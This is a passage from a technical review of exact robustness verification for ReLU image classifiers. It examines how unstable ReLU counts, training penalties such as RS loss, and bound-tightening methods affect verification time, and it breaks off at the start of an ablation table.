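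More recent software also handles this kind of network quickly. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with the same number of ReLUs, 107,496, at the same radius of 8/255. It settled all 100 images, taking an average of 2 seconds per image.

The other outlier is the network with one hidden layer. It has only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, but it was the slowest at 312.43 seconds. The large convolutional network at radius 0.1 has almost the same unstable count, 312, but the smaller network needed 567 times as many nodes. Loose bounds can't inflate the smaller network's unstable count, because interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer and this network has no other hidden layer, so all 298 units do switch within the region. The verifier also failed to eliminate any wrong labels, so every query had to cover all nine.

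Some of the difficulty seems to arise because this network was trained to minimise a semidefinite bound, whereas the MILP solver starts from the triangle relaxation. The incomplete verifier based on the semidefinite bound certified 372 images on which the exact verifier timed out. Tjeng and colleagues also found that many of the network's weights were close to zero. Such weights make the MILP larger and can cause numerical problems in the solver.

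They tested this by zeroing the smallest 90% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second, then rescaling the rest. The mean verification time fell from 312.4 to 22.2 seconds, while the test error rose from 4.18% to 4.93%. The new network still had 500 ReLUs, but they don't report how many were unstable, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification was faster because fewer units were unstable or because the problem at each node was simpler. Leaving out both outliers raises the correlation between unstable count and time to 0.82, but there is no good reason to exclude them, since they are correct measurements and show how wrong a prediction based on the count can be.

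### What the averages leave out

The mean time includes the build time, when the verifier computes bounds before the search. For the small convolutional network at radius 0.1, the build took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds and the search took 0.08 seconds, so the total barely reflects how hard the search was.

For the same network design with LP training, verification time did not follow the unstable count across four MNIST radii. The setting with the fewest unstable ReLUs, 116, was the slowest at 7.32 seconds. Mean nodes tracked the count better, rising from 1.91 to 57.32 as the radius grew from 0.1 to 0.4, while the unstable count rose by 42% overall. On the large convolutional network, the unstable count rose from 312 at radius 0.1 to 576 at radius 0.3, while time roughly doubled and nodes rose by a factor of 37.

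The time limit affects the mean times of the slowest networks. In the one-layer network, 16.45% of images reached the limit. If each counts as 1,200 seconds, they account for about 197 of the 312 seconds in the mean, and their true times could be much longer. In the adversarially trained convolutional network, 3% of images reached the limit, accounting for about 36 of the 136 seconds. The true ratio of mean times between the two matched networks is therefore probably larger than 39. The limit also cuts off the node counts, so it affects both columns of coefficients.

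Averages also hide the differences between images. In nine of the eleven settings, the typical image needed no branching, so a few hard queries account for most of the mean node count. A correlation between network averages can't show whether those hard queries are the ones with the most unstable ReLUs.

### Later results on GPUs

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide a more modern test in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. They used a machine with four GPUs to run α,β-CROWN on 12 MNIST networks, one for each combination of three architectures and four training methods. They tested each network on 1,000 images at three radii, with a limit of 120 seconds per query. Two of the architectures have 4,804 ReLUs and the third has 48,064, the same totals as the small and large convolutional networks in the 2017 data.

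Liu and colleagues report the average percentage of stable ReLUs and the mean verification time. The unstable count is the percentage of unstable ReLUs multiplied by the size of the network. The rank correlations with mean time are as follows.

| Radius | Unstable count, all 12 networks | Total ReLUs, all 12 networks | Unstable count, the eight networks with 4,804 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
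| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

At radius 0.1, the coefficient for the unstable count is almost the same as in the 2017 data, but the total number of ReLUs predicts verification time equally well. The large networks had both more unstable ReLUs and longer times, so we can't separate the two explanations by comparing all 12. The last column removes the effect of size, and at radius 0.1 little of the relationship remains. The eight smaller networks all took between 3.0 and 5.2 seconds, which probably includes a good deal of fixed overhead and little search. As the radius grows and the queries get harder, the unstable count becomes a much better predictor of verification time.

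The 0.93 at radius 0.3 needs some care because many queries reached the 120-second limit, so the mean time there largely measures how many were left unfinished. The limit can also hide differences between networks. On the large architecture at this radius, the network trained with the method of Liu and colleagues had 52.5% stable ReLUs, while the other three had almost none. All four averaged between 106.6 and 108.4 seconds, and the verifier proved no properties for any of them. Halving the unstable count had no visible effect because the queries were still too hard.

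Networks with similar counts can also take quite different times to verify. At radius 0.2, three of the smaller networks had about 1,540, 1,630 and 1,650 unstable ReLUs and took 8.7, 30.2 and 12.8 seconds, respectively. Another network, with the same architecture as the slowest of these, had about 3,470 unstable ReLUs but took only 20.8 seconds.

On CIFAR-10, the unstable count tracks verification time more closely. Liu and colleagues tested three architectures, again with four training methods each, and used a limit of 180 seconds. At the smallest radius, 2/255, the four networks rank the same by unstable count as by mean time in two of the architectures. In the third, the two slowest networks swap places. Each comparison has only four networks, but they are all the same size, so the total number of ReLUs can't explain the differences in time.

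Some queries also finish quickly because the property is false. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images the same size as MNIST digits, one large network had 96.2% unstable ReLUs and a mean time of 33.0 seconds at radius 0.1. Two others with slightly fewer unstable ReLUs averaged 68.4 and 79.7 seconds. The first network was easy to attack, so the verifier often found a counterexample without a long search. When Liu and colleagues counted only proofs and timeouts, its mean rose to 118.6 seconds, the longest of the four networks with that architecture. The unstable count is therefore a better guide to the time needed for a proof than to the average time across all queries.

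The total number of ReLUs is also a poor guide to verification difficulty in other recent data. Liao and colleagues tested seven networks, including the 500-ReLU network on which α,β-CROWN left half of the images undecided. With the same limit of 2,000 seconds, the verifier left 20% undecided on a network with 16,634 ReLUs and none on the ResNet with 107,496. Across the seven networks, the rank correlation between size and the percentage undecided is about -0.68. This doesn't mean that adding ReLUs makes a network easier to verify, because the radii differ and the ResNet's training was designed to help verification. Liao and colleagues don't give unstable counts for these networks, so their results support only the claim that total size is a poor predictor.

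The order also depends on the verifier. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight exact verifiers on collections drawn from 79 networks, with a limit of one hour per query. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, the GPU verifiers α,β-CROWN and BaDNB each solved many queries faster than the other. BaDNB solved 2,332 of the 2,500 queries there and α,β-CROWN solved 1,828, but on MNIST α,β-CROWN solved more, with 2,247 to BaDNB's 1,188.

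Some of these gaps arose because the software couldn't handle certain networks, so they aren't evidence of how hard the queries were. But the differences in speed on individual queries still limit what an unstable count can predict. Under a fixed bounding method, a query has the same count whichever verifier then searches it, so the count can't match both verifiers' results when they find different queries harder.

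## Does training a network to have fewer unstable ReLUs make it faster to verify?

Several groups have trained the same architecture with and without a penalty on unstable ReLUs, then verified both networks. The penalty usually made verification faster, often several times faster. This tests whether unstable ReLUs slow verification more directly than comparing existing networks, which also differ in their weights, training and robustness. But none of the methods changes only the number of unstable ReLUs. Training can also tighten the bounds of ReLUs that stay unstable, make the weights sparser, or widen the margin between the correct label and the others, and any of these could speed up verification by itself.

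### A penalty on unstable ReLUs

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, introduced a penalty called RS loss, which later studies use as a baseline. A ReLU is stable if its bounds l and u have the same sign, so the product of the two signs would identify stable ReLUs. But that product jumps between -1 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient for training to follow. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function, summed over all ReLUs:

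RS loss = the sum of -tanh(1 + lu)

Tanh rises smoothly from -1 to 1. If l and u have the same sign, lu is positive and the ReLU's term lies between about -0.76 and -1. If they have opposite signs, lu is negative and the term rises towards 1. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a chosen weight times the RS loss, which pushes the two bounds towards the same sign. Training has to recompute the bounds constantly, so it uses interval arithmetic or a tighter version of it.

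However, the term can fall while a ReLU stays unstable. Narrowing the ReLU's bounds from -1 and 1 to -0.1 and 0.1 lowers the term from 0 to about -0.76. Making the ReLU stable could lower it only to -1, so narrowing the bounds achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction.

The triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU has corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so its area is -lu/2. The ReLU's RS term therefore depends only on this area, and lowering the term tightens the relaxation even if the ReLU stays unstable. A speedup from RS loss could come from fewer unstable ReLUs, smaller triangles on the remaining ones, or both.

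### Speedups on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks that differed only in the weight on RS loss. They verified them at radius 0.1 using the MILP verifier that produced the 2017 data, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The network with a weight of 0.0005 had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as the one with no RS loss, and the solver was 65 times faster on it. Its test accuracy was 1.00 percentage point lower.

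The factor of 65 covers only the solve time. Without RS loss, the solve averaged 6.43 seconds and the build 9.61 seconds, so a 65-fold speedup reduces the solve to about 0.1 seconds. Xiao and colleagues report build times of at least 4 seconds for comparable MNIST networks, so the total time probably fell by a factor of four at most.

For their main comparison, they chose the RS weight separately for each dataset and radius. On MNIST they kept the drop in accuracy below half a point. The last two columns below are calculated from their mean times, and each arrow goes from the value for the network trained without RS loss to the value for the one trained with it.

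| Data, radius | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time (s) | Test accuracy (%) | Solve speedup | Speedup including build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278.2 → 101.0 | 6.43 → 0.49 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 13.1 | 2.9 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198.3 → 108.4 | 9.41 → 1.13 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 160.9 → 101.5 | 11.80 → 2.78 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360.0 → 234.3 | 21.75 → 13.50 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
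| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 665.9 → 54.2 | 82.91 → 22.33 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

In the first four rows, smaller percentage reductions in unstable ReLUs come with smaller speedups, as we would expect if the count mattered. The last row is an exception, because RS loss removed 92% of the unstable ReLUs, the largest reduction in the table, but the solver became only 3.7 times faster. The time limit hides some of the gain, because about a quarter of the test images timed out on the network without RS loss.

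Even so, the CIFAR-10 network with 54.2 unstable ReLUs took 22.33 seconds per solve, while the MNIST network with 101.0 took 0.49 seconds. Timeouts account for only about 3 of the 22 seconds, since about 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 images timed out on the network with RS loss. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some solves took a long time despite having few binary variables, and leave the cause as an open question.

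Training with RS loss can also be followed by faster verification when it doesn't reduce the number of unstable ReLUs. Xiao and colleagues trained a second set of networks using plain interval arithmetic for the bounds. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the network trained with RS loss had 179.0 unstable ReLUs, compared with 160.9 for the one trained without it, but its mean solve time was 6.43 seconds instead of 11.80. Smaller triangle relaxations could explain the speedup. The network trained with RS loss was also easier to attack, so the verifier refuted more queries, which can be quick. With only one network of each kind, the difference could also be partly chance.

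### Sparser weights as a rival cause

The networks trained without RS loss in these comparisons had already gone through three steps that made them easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues report the effect of each step on MNIST at radius 0.1, so their results also show how much faster verification can get without RS loss.

| Training, with each step added to the previous ones | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time (s) | Build time (s) | Proved robust |
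|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,517.9 | 2,970.43 | 650.93 | 19.00% |
| Penalty on the size of weights | 505.3 | 21.99 | 79.13 | 82.17% |
| Zeroing small weights | 502.7 | 11.71 | 19.30 | 89.13% |
| Removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 278.2 | 6.43 | 9.61 | 91.58% |
| RS loss | 101.0 | 0.49 | 4.98 | 94.33% |

The first row isn't fully comparable with the others because it covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each. L1 regularisation, which penalises weights and drives many of them close to zero, gave by far the largest speedup. It also removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs, so the speedup could have come from sparser weights, fewer unstable ReLUs, or both.

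Sparsity speeds up verification even when the number of unstable ReLUs barely changes. Xiao and colleagues then set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. The unstable count dropped only from 505.3 to 502.7, but the mean solve time fell from 21.99 to 11.71 seconds and the build time by a factor of four. The share of images that timed out fell from about 14% to 6%. Zeroing weights leaves fewer variables and terms in the linear programs, so the solver can finish more of the search within the time limit.

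The fourth row shows a more direct change to the count. Xiao and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ReLUs that were active on fewer than 10% of the training images. They replaced ReLUs that were inactive on fewer than 10% with the identity function, which passes its input through unchanged. Both the unstable count and the solve time fell by 45%. This is evidence that the count affects solve time, although deleting a ReLU also deletes its weights.

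The earlier test that zeroed small weights in the one-layer MNIST network supports the same conclusion. Zeroing 80% of the first layer's weights instead of 90% still made verification 4.5 times faster and raised the test error by only 0.04 percentage points. But without the unstable ReLU counts after zeroing, this test is weaker evidence than the step above in which the count stayed almost fixed.

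Xiao and colleagues give both an unstable ReLU count and a solve time for 23 networks. The rank correlation between the two is 0.68, close to the 0.67 across the eleven settings in the 2017 data. It is 0.84 for the 15 MNIST networks and 0.48 for the eight CIFAR-10 networks. Leaving out only the CIFAR-10 network with 54.2 unstable ReLUs raises the overall correlation to 0.83. One of the 23 networks had the longer time limit, but it would be the slowest under either limit, so its rank doesn't change.

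### Eighteen training methods and three verifiers

Xiao and colleagues used one verifier and one penalty. In *Training for Verification* (2024), Xu, Mozumder and colleagues tested 18 training methods, pairing three ways of stabilising ReLUs with six ways of estimating which ReLUs are unstable. The stabilising methods include RS loss and stable pruning, which repeatedly removes ReLUs that are close to always inactive and lets the rest of the network adapt.

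The third, bias shaping, comes closest to changing only the number of unstable ReLUs. It shifts the constant added to a ReLU's input just enough to move the bound nearer zero to zero. For example, if the bounds are -3 and 0.2, it subtracts 0.2, and they become -3.2 and 0. The interval is still 3.2 wide, but the ReLU is now always inactive. Other things can still change, because a stable ReLU can tighten the bounds in later layers and training continues to adjust the weights.

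Xu and colleagues used three architectures: MNIST networks with two and six hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each, and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. They trained every version five times from different random starting points and gave each network 50 queries. They ran the verifiers α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum on one processor core with a limit of 300 seconds.

RS loss raised the share of stable ReLUs by more than 26 percentage points on the two-layer network and by 55 points on the six-layer one, with no loss of accuracy. The convolutional network was already mostly stable, and the best method that kept its accuracy added only about one point. The speedups broadly followed these gains. MN-BaB was 14 times faster on the two-layer network, nnenum was up to 5 times faster on the six-layer network, and α,β-CROWN sped up only modestly on the convolutional one. Across these combinations of verifier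 and network, RS loss let verifiers solve up to 5.92 times as many queries.

Xu and colleagues averaged times only over solved queries, so stabilising a network can change which queries enter the average. The MN-BaB result is the easiest to interpret because MN-BaB solved all 50 queries on the ordinary two-layer network and still solved all 50 with almost all the training methods. When the training methods gave up about one point of accuracy, verification was more than 30 times faster.

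Bias shaping also helped. On the two-layer network, it made a further 7% of the ReLUs stable and lowered accuracy by just over one point. With a similar loss of accuracy, α,β-CROWN solved 1.67 times as many queries. This is some of the better evidence that the number of unstable ReLUs itself matters, because bias shaping moves bounds past zero and doesn't directly reward narrower bounds or sparser weights.

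But changes in robustness could also explain some of the speedups. Xu and colleagues chose radii at which verifiers proved and refuted similar numbers of properties, because queries at radii far from that point are often easy. If a training method makes a network much more or less robust, that point moves to a different radius, and queries at the original radii become easier regardless of how many ReLUs are unstable. They report test accuracy but not accuracy under attack, so we can't tell how large this effect was. They also measured the share of stable ReLUs with a fourth verifier, NeuralSAT, and a different bounding method could give different counts.

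### Consistent behaviour and output margins

The training method of Liu and colleagues, which produced some of the networks in the previous section, searches near each training image for another image on which the ReLUs behave as differently as possible, then penalises the difference. It does this without computing bounds. For each layer, it treats the ReLU inputs as a vector and measures how closely the vectors for the two images point in the same direction. This approximates the fraction of ReLUs whose inputs stay on the same side of zero.

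The penalty also includes the difference between the network's final outputs on the two images. Limiting that difference helps keep the correct class's score highest throughout the region, which makes the property easier to prove even if the number of unstable ReLUs stays the same.

One of Liu and colleagues' MNIST comparisons limits how much of the improvement in verification robustness can explain. On the large architecture at radius 0.2, they compared RS loss alone with RS loss plus their penalty. Adding the penalty raised the share of stable ReLUs from 4.3% to 78.9% and the share of properties α,β-CROWN could prove from 1.5% to 88.5%. The mean time, counting both proofs and timeouts, fell from 118.3 to 15.8 seconds. Accuracy under attack hardly changed, from 96.0% to 95.7%, and test accuracy fell by half a percentage point. So the attack failed on about as many images as before, but the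 verifier could now prove most of them robust. The comparison doesn't rule out larger margins as a cause, because accuracy under attack measures only whether the label changed, not how close it came to changing.

In a comparison on Fashion-MNIST, however, the network with fewer unstable ReLUs was harder to verify. At radius 0.3, one of the networks with 4,804 ReLUs had about 2,050 unstable ReLUs after consistency training and 4,200 after training with RS loss. α,β-CROWN proved 17.4% of the consistency-trained network's properties, compared with 30.0% for the other network, and took 79.8 seconds instead of 56.8 on proofs and timeouts. Accuracy under attack was almost the same, at 59.5% and 58.9%.

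Liu and colleagues don't report bound widths or weight sparsity for these networks, so the reason is unclear. One possibility is that RS loss shrinks the triangle relaxations of ReLUs that it fails to stabilise, while the consistency penalty never uses those ReLUs' bounds. If so, the network with twice as many unstable ReLUs could have had the tighter relaxation.

### Separating the count from the bounds

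Newer penalties are designed more carefully to move a ReLU's bounds past zero rather than just narrow them. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses a penalty that pushes the slope of the triangle's upper edge, u/(u - l), away from 1/2. The slope is 1/2 when zero lies midway between the bounds, and it approaches 0 or 1 as the ReLU gets closer to being always inactive or always active. Shrinking both bounds by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged, so training can't satisfy this penalty just by narrowing the bounds, whereas it partly can with RS loss.

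*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) applies the same idea to networks that stand in for a more complicated function inside an optimisation problem. These problems use the same kind of MILP as exact verification. The paper proposes one penalty on the width of the bounds, to tighten the linear relaxation, and another on each ReLU's distance from stability, to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs and therefore of binary variables. With separate weights on the two penalties, an experiment could vary one weight while holding the other fixed.

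Even the distance penalty can tighten the relaxation without lowering the count, as the paper points out. Suppose a ReLU's bounds move from -1 and 1.1 to -0.1 and 2. The width is still 2.1 and the ReLU is still unstable, but the triangle's largest possible error at z = 0 falls from about 0.52 to 0.10. To isolate the effect of the count, an experiment would need networks with different numbers of unstable ReLUs but equally tight relaxations and similar weights and margins.

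### The cost in accuracy

If every ReLU is stable in a region, the network is linear there. This needn't hurt accuracy, because a ReLU can still be active in one image's region and inactive in another's. But a strong penalty on instability restricts the functions the network can learn. Xiao and colleagues suggest that MNIST accuracy fell so little because most networks have more parameters than they need, and that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

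Their CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255 lost 10.24 points of test accuracy. RS loss raised the share of images the verifier proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. After counting the counterexamples the verifier found, the true share of robust images is between 20.27% and 22.74% with RS loss, and between 7.09% and 31.28% without it. The original network could therefore be more robust. RS loss mainly reduced the number of undecided images.

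Liu and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly by varying the weight on their consistency penalty. They trained a small CIFAR-10 architecture at radius 2/255 and ran 50 queries on each version with α,β-CROWN.

| Weight on the penalty | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stable ReLUs | Properties proved | Mean time for proofs and timeouts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 180 |
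| 1 | 72.2% | 49.1% | 42.1% | 22% | 96.1 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 53.2% | 60.9% | 34% | 71.0 |
| 6 | 67.1% | 52.5% | 71.8% | 32% | 42.9 |
| 9 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 74.3% | 32% | 34.4 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 1 made the network far more robust, so the extra proofs can't all be due to stability. Raising it from 3 to 9 barely changed accuracy under attack, but the share of unstable ReLUs fell by about a third, the mean verification time halved, and test accuracy dropped by four points. The verifier didn't prove more properties, so the time saved came from faster proofs or from refuting queries that would otherwise have timed out.

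Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks to similar test accuracies, which makes the comparison between training methods fairer. On the largest architecture, four methods produced networks with accuracies between 77.0% and 78.0%. The network trained with consistency training had 80.1% stable ReLUs, while the others had between 17.0% and 27.7%. α,β-CROWN proved 25.6% of the properties for that network and at most 5.5% for each of the others. The four networks ranked in the same order by share of stable ReLUs as by mean time over proofs and timeouts.

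The advantage nearly disappeared at higher accuracy. Ordinary training without a robustness penalty reached 84.2% on this architecture. At 83.3%, the network with consistency training had only 5.6% stable ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN proved 1% of its properties. The method did better on the smallest architecture, where ordinary training reached 77.6%. At 75.0% accuracy, 46.3% of the ReLUs were stable and α,β-CROWN proved a third of the properties.

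## How do tighter bounds make ReLUs stable before the search, and what do they cost?

Retraining isn't an option when the network is already in use or came from someone else. A verifier can still reduce the number of unstable ReLUs by computing tighter pre-activation bounds before the search. The methods range from interval arithmetic to solving a MILP for each bound.

### Keeping track of shared inputs

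Interval arithmetic put s in [0, 4] in the small network because it keeps no record of which inputs produce each unit's values.

To get tighter bounds for RS loss, Xiao and colleagues extended interval arithmetic by writing the output of each always-active ReLU in terms of the previous layer, so that shared terms cancel. In their example, an input x between 0 and 1 feeds two ReLUs with inputs x + 2 and 2 - x, and the next unit adds their outputs. Plain interval arithmetic puts the sum between 3 and 5. But both ReLUs are always active, so the sum is (x + 2) + (2 - x) = 4.

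Linear bound propagation does the same for unstable ReLUs, using the triangle's upper line and a single lower line, h ≥ αz. To find an upper bound on a unit's input, the verifier writes that input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It replaces each positively weighted output with its upper line and each negatively weighted output with its lower line. This gives a linear function of the layer before, and the verifier repeats the step until it has a linear function of the network's inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to calculate.

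In the small network, the upper lines for h1 and h2 add up to s ≤ x1 + 2, as in the earlier root bound, so s is at most 3 instead of 4. This proves that b1 = s - 3.5 is always inactive.

Salman and colleagues show that several verifiers work this way and differ mainly in the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin uses the same slope as the upper line, while CROWN chooses a slope for each ReLU. The best choice depends on the quantity being bounded. With α = 0 for both ReLUs, the lower bound on s is 0, which is exact, while α = 1/2 gives s ≥ x1, so only s ≥ -1. But for a unit with input s - x1, α = 1/2 gives the exact lower bound of 0, while α = 0 gives -1. α-CROWN therefore starts with initial slopes and improves them by gradient steps. It can stop at any time because any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound.

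Bounding a unit requires a backward pass through all the layers before it, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the depth. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. Optimising the slopes multiplies the work by the number of gradient steps.

### One optimisation problem per bound

Linear programs are slower than linear bound propagation but can give tighter bounds. To bound one ReLU's input, the verifier maximises and then minimises it subject to the triangles of all the earlier unstable ReLUs. The linear program uses both lower edges of each triangle at once, while bound propagation has to choose a single lower line. With the same triangles, linear bound propagation can at best match the linear program, whatever slopes it uses.

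Tightening the bounds this way takes two linear programs per ReLU, and each program grows with the number of layers before that ReLU. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that the computation scales badly for deep and large networks. The programs within a layer are independent and can run in parallel, but they can't start until the previous layer's bounds are known. Salman and colleagues spread the work over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

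In their results for an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, linear bound propagation with slopes set by a simple rule failed to certify 71.34% of the test images at radius 0.1. Solving a linear program for every bound lowered this to 61.59%. An exact MILP verifier with an hour per image failed to certify 34.37%, so the linear programs closed only about a quarter of the gap between bound propagation and the exact verifier. Optimised slopes would probably have given a figure between 61.59% and 71.34%.

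The tightest method restores the binary variables of the earlier unstable ReLUs and solves a MILP for each bound. The bounds are exact if the solver finishes, which can take exponential time. Tjeng and colleagues point out that stopping the solver early still gives a valid bound, because while it searches for the maximum it keeps a proven upper limit that falls over time.

### The small network under three sets of bounds

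Here is the effect of tighter bounds on the small network, where the query is whether y exceeds 1.4. In each case the verifier computes the bounds once and keeps them throughout the search. At each node, it solves a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation.

| Bounding method | Range of s | b1 | b2 | b3 | Unstable ReLUs | Root bound on y | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 4] | [-3.5, 0.5] | [-2.5, 1.5] | [-1, 3] | 5 | 0.25 | 7 |
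| Linear programs | [0, 3] | [-3.5, -0.5] | [-2.5, 0.5] | [-1, 2] | 4 | 7/6 | 3 |
| Exact (MILP) | [0, 2] | [-3.5, -1.5] | [-2.5, -0.5] | [-1, 1] | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The ReLUs at a1 and a2 are unstable in every row because each is active for some inputs and inactive for others. Here, linear bound propagation with α = 0 gives the same bounds as the linear programs with far less computation.

With the linear-program bounds, b1 is always inactive, so r1 = 0. The upper edges for the other two ReLUs are r2 ≤ s/6 and r3 ≤ 2s/3. Since s ≤ x1 + 2,

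y = x1 + 3 - r2 - r3 ≥ x1 + 3 - (5/6)(x1 + 2) = x1/6 + 4/3

This is lowest at x1 = -1, where it equals 7/6, or about 1.17. That is below 1.4, so the verifier splits b3. If b3 is inactive, r3 = 0 and s is at most 1, so y is at least 2 - 1/6, or about 1.83. If b3 is active, r3 = s - 1 and y is at least 5/3 - x1/6, which is never below 1.5. Both lower bounds exceed 1.4, so the search ends after three nodes.

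With exact bounds, r1 and r2 are both 0, and the upper edge for b3 is r3 ≤ s/2. So y is at least x1 + 3 - (x1 + 2)/2 = x1/2 + 2, which is at least 1.5. The root bound therefore proves the property without a split.

### Fewer binary variables and smaller triangles

Tighter bounds remove binary variables by proving ReLUs stable, and they shrink the triangles of ReLUs that stay unstable. For example, the area of the triangle at b3 falls from 1.5 with interval bounds to 1 with linear-program bounds and 0.5 with exact bounds.

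Suppose the verifier has already proved b1 and b2 inactive, which leaves three unstable ReLUs, the true number. The root bound still depends on the upper bound for b3:

| Upper bound on b3 | Unstable ReLUs | Root bound on y | Proves y > 1.4 without a split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.25 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 4/3 | no |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | yes |

So the verifier needs the smaller triangle at b3 as well as stabilising b1 and b2. The unstable count doesn't reflect the difference, because it is the same in all three rows.

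The lower bound matters for the same reason. If the verifier used α = 1/2 when bounding s from below, the lower bound for b3 would fall from -1 to -2. Since the upper bound is 2, the area of its triangle would double, again without changing the number of unstable ReLUs. A verifier can avoid this by keeping the tightest lower and upper bounds from all the methods it has tried.

The smaller triangles also account for much of the improvement from interval to linear-program bounds. Proving b1 inactive while keeping the interval triangles for b2 and b3 raises the root bound from 0.25 to 0.625. Shrinking those two triangles instead, with b1 left unstable, raises it to about 1.04. Doing both raises it to 7/6, or about 1.17.

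### How loose bounds spread through the layers

Loose bounds in one layer make it harder to prove ReLUs stable in the next. The linear program for s works well partly because the bounds for a1 and a2 are exact. If a cruder method had put them in [-3, 3] instead of [-2, 2], the upper edges would become h1 ≤ (a1 + 3)/2 and h2 ≤ (a2 + 3)/2, so s could reach 4 and b1 would be unstable again. A verifier can therefore lose most of the benefit of a tight method on one layer if it used a loose one on the layer before.

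Xiao and colleagues measured the difference on six MNIST networks, each with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 ReLUs. They counted unstable ReLUs using plain interval arithmetic, improved interval arithmetic and their MILP verifier. Even the verifier's counts, which they call exact, may include ReLUs that never switch, because it used its default setting, which computes bounds by linear programming. The totals and the last column below are calculated from their counts for each layer.

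| Radius, training | Third layer, verifier | Third layer, improved interval | Third layer, plain interval | All layers, verifier | All layers, plain interval | Excess over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, without RS loss | 31.73 | 43.40 | 69.96 | 278.2 | 319.5 | 15% |
| 0.1, with RS loss | 14.67 | 18.97 | 33.51 | 101.0 | 120.5 | 19% |
| 0.2, without RS loss | 37.92 | 48.88 | 69.75 | 198.3 | 230.2 | 16% |
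| 0.2, with RS loss | 24.05 | 28.40 | 40.47 | 108.4 | 124.9 | 15% |
| 0.3, without RS loss | 40.74 | 46.00 | 48.27 | 160.9 | 168.6 | 5% |
| 0.3, with RS loss | 28.64 | 31.19 | 32.13 | 101.5 | 105.0 | 3% |

All three methods give the same count in the first layer, where interval arithmetic is exact, and in the second layer the overcount is never more than 1.7%. In the third layer, plain interval arithmetic overcounts by 12.2% to 128.5%, and the improved version by at most 36.8%.

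The overall excess is much smaller, at most 19%, because most of the unstable ReLUs are in the second layer. But these networks have only three layers of ReLUs, and the errors can grow more in deeper networks.

The gap between linear-program bounds and MILP bounds grows with depth too. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, compared the two on 96 fully connected MNIST networks. The bounds were very similar overall, but the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, the linear-program bound was twice as large as the MILP bound.

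Liao and colleagues directly tested how bounds on early layers affect bounds on later ones, using the MNIST network with five layers of 100 ReLUs that was so hard to verify with α,β-CROWN. They bounded the third layer twice, once after bounding the second layer with linear programs and once after bounding it with MILPs that had a limited number of binary variables. The tighter second-layer bounds from the MILPs made the third-layer bounds much narrower.

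### Progressive tightening

A verifier doesn't need the tightest possible bound for every ReLU. Once it has proved that a ReLU's upper bound is at most 0, the output is always 0, and the exact value of the bound no longer matters. Tjeng and colleagues used this to avoid unnecessary linear programs. Their method, progressive tightening, takes a list of bounding methods in order of cost and does the following for each ReLU:

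1. Compute an upper bound with the cheapest method, and keep it if it is the best so far.
2. If the best upper bound is at most 0, stop, because the ReLU is always inactive.
3. Compute a lower bound with the same method, and keep it if it is the best so far.
4. If the best lower bound is at least 0, stop, because the ReLU is always active.
5. Otherwise, repeat with the next method, and treat the ReLU as unstable if none is left.

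They used only interval arithmetic and linear programs, but the list can include other methods, such as linear bound propagation, which would go between the two. In the first layer they always stopped at interval arithmetic, because no method gives tighter bounds there. They also stopped refining the bounds for an output label once they had eliminated it.

In the small network, computing both bounds for all seven ReLUs would take 14 linear programs, but progressive tightening needs only five. Interval arithmetic is enough for the first layer, one program proves b1 inactive, and b2 and b3 need two each. If the list continued with MILPs, one would prove b2 inactive and two more would tighten the bounds for b3.

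But even five programs are more than the tighter bounds save here. With interval bounds, the verifier solves seven linear programs, one per search node. With linear-program bounds, it solves eight, five before the search and three during it. Tightening is more worthwhile when the search is larger or when the verifier can reuse the bounds. For example, bounds for one image apply to all nine wrong labels, because they depend on the network and the input region but not on the property being checked.

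Tjeng and colleagues tested their optimisations by removing them one at a time on the robustly trained MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, at radius 0.1.

| Change to the verifier | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Mean nodes | Median nodes | Timed out |
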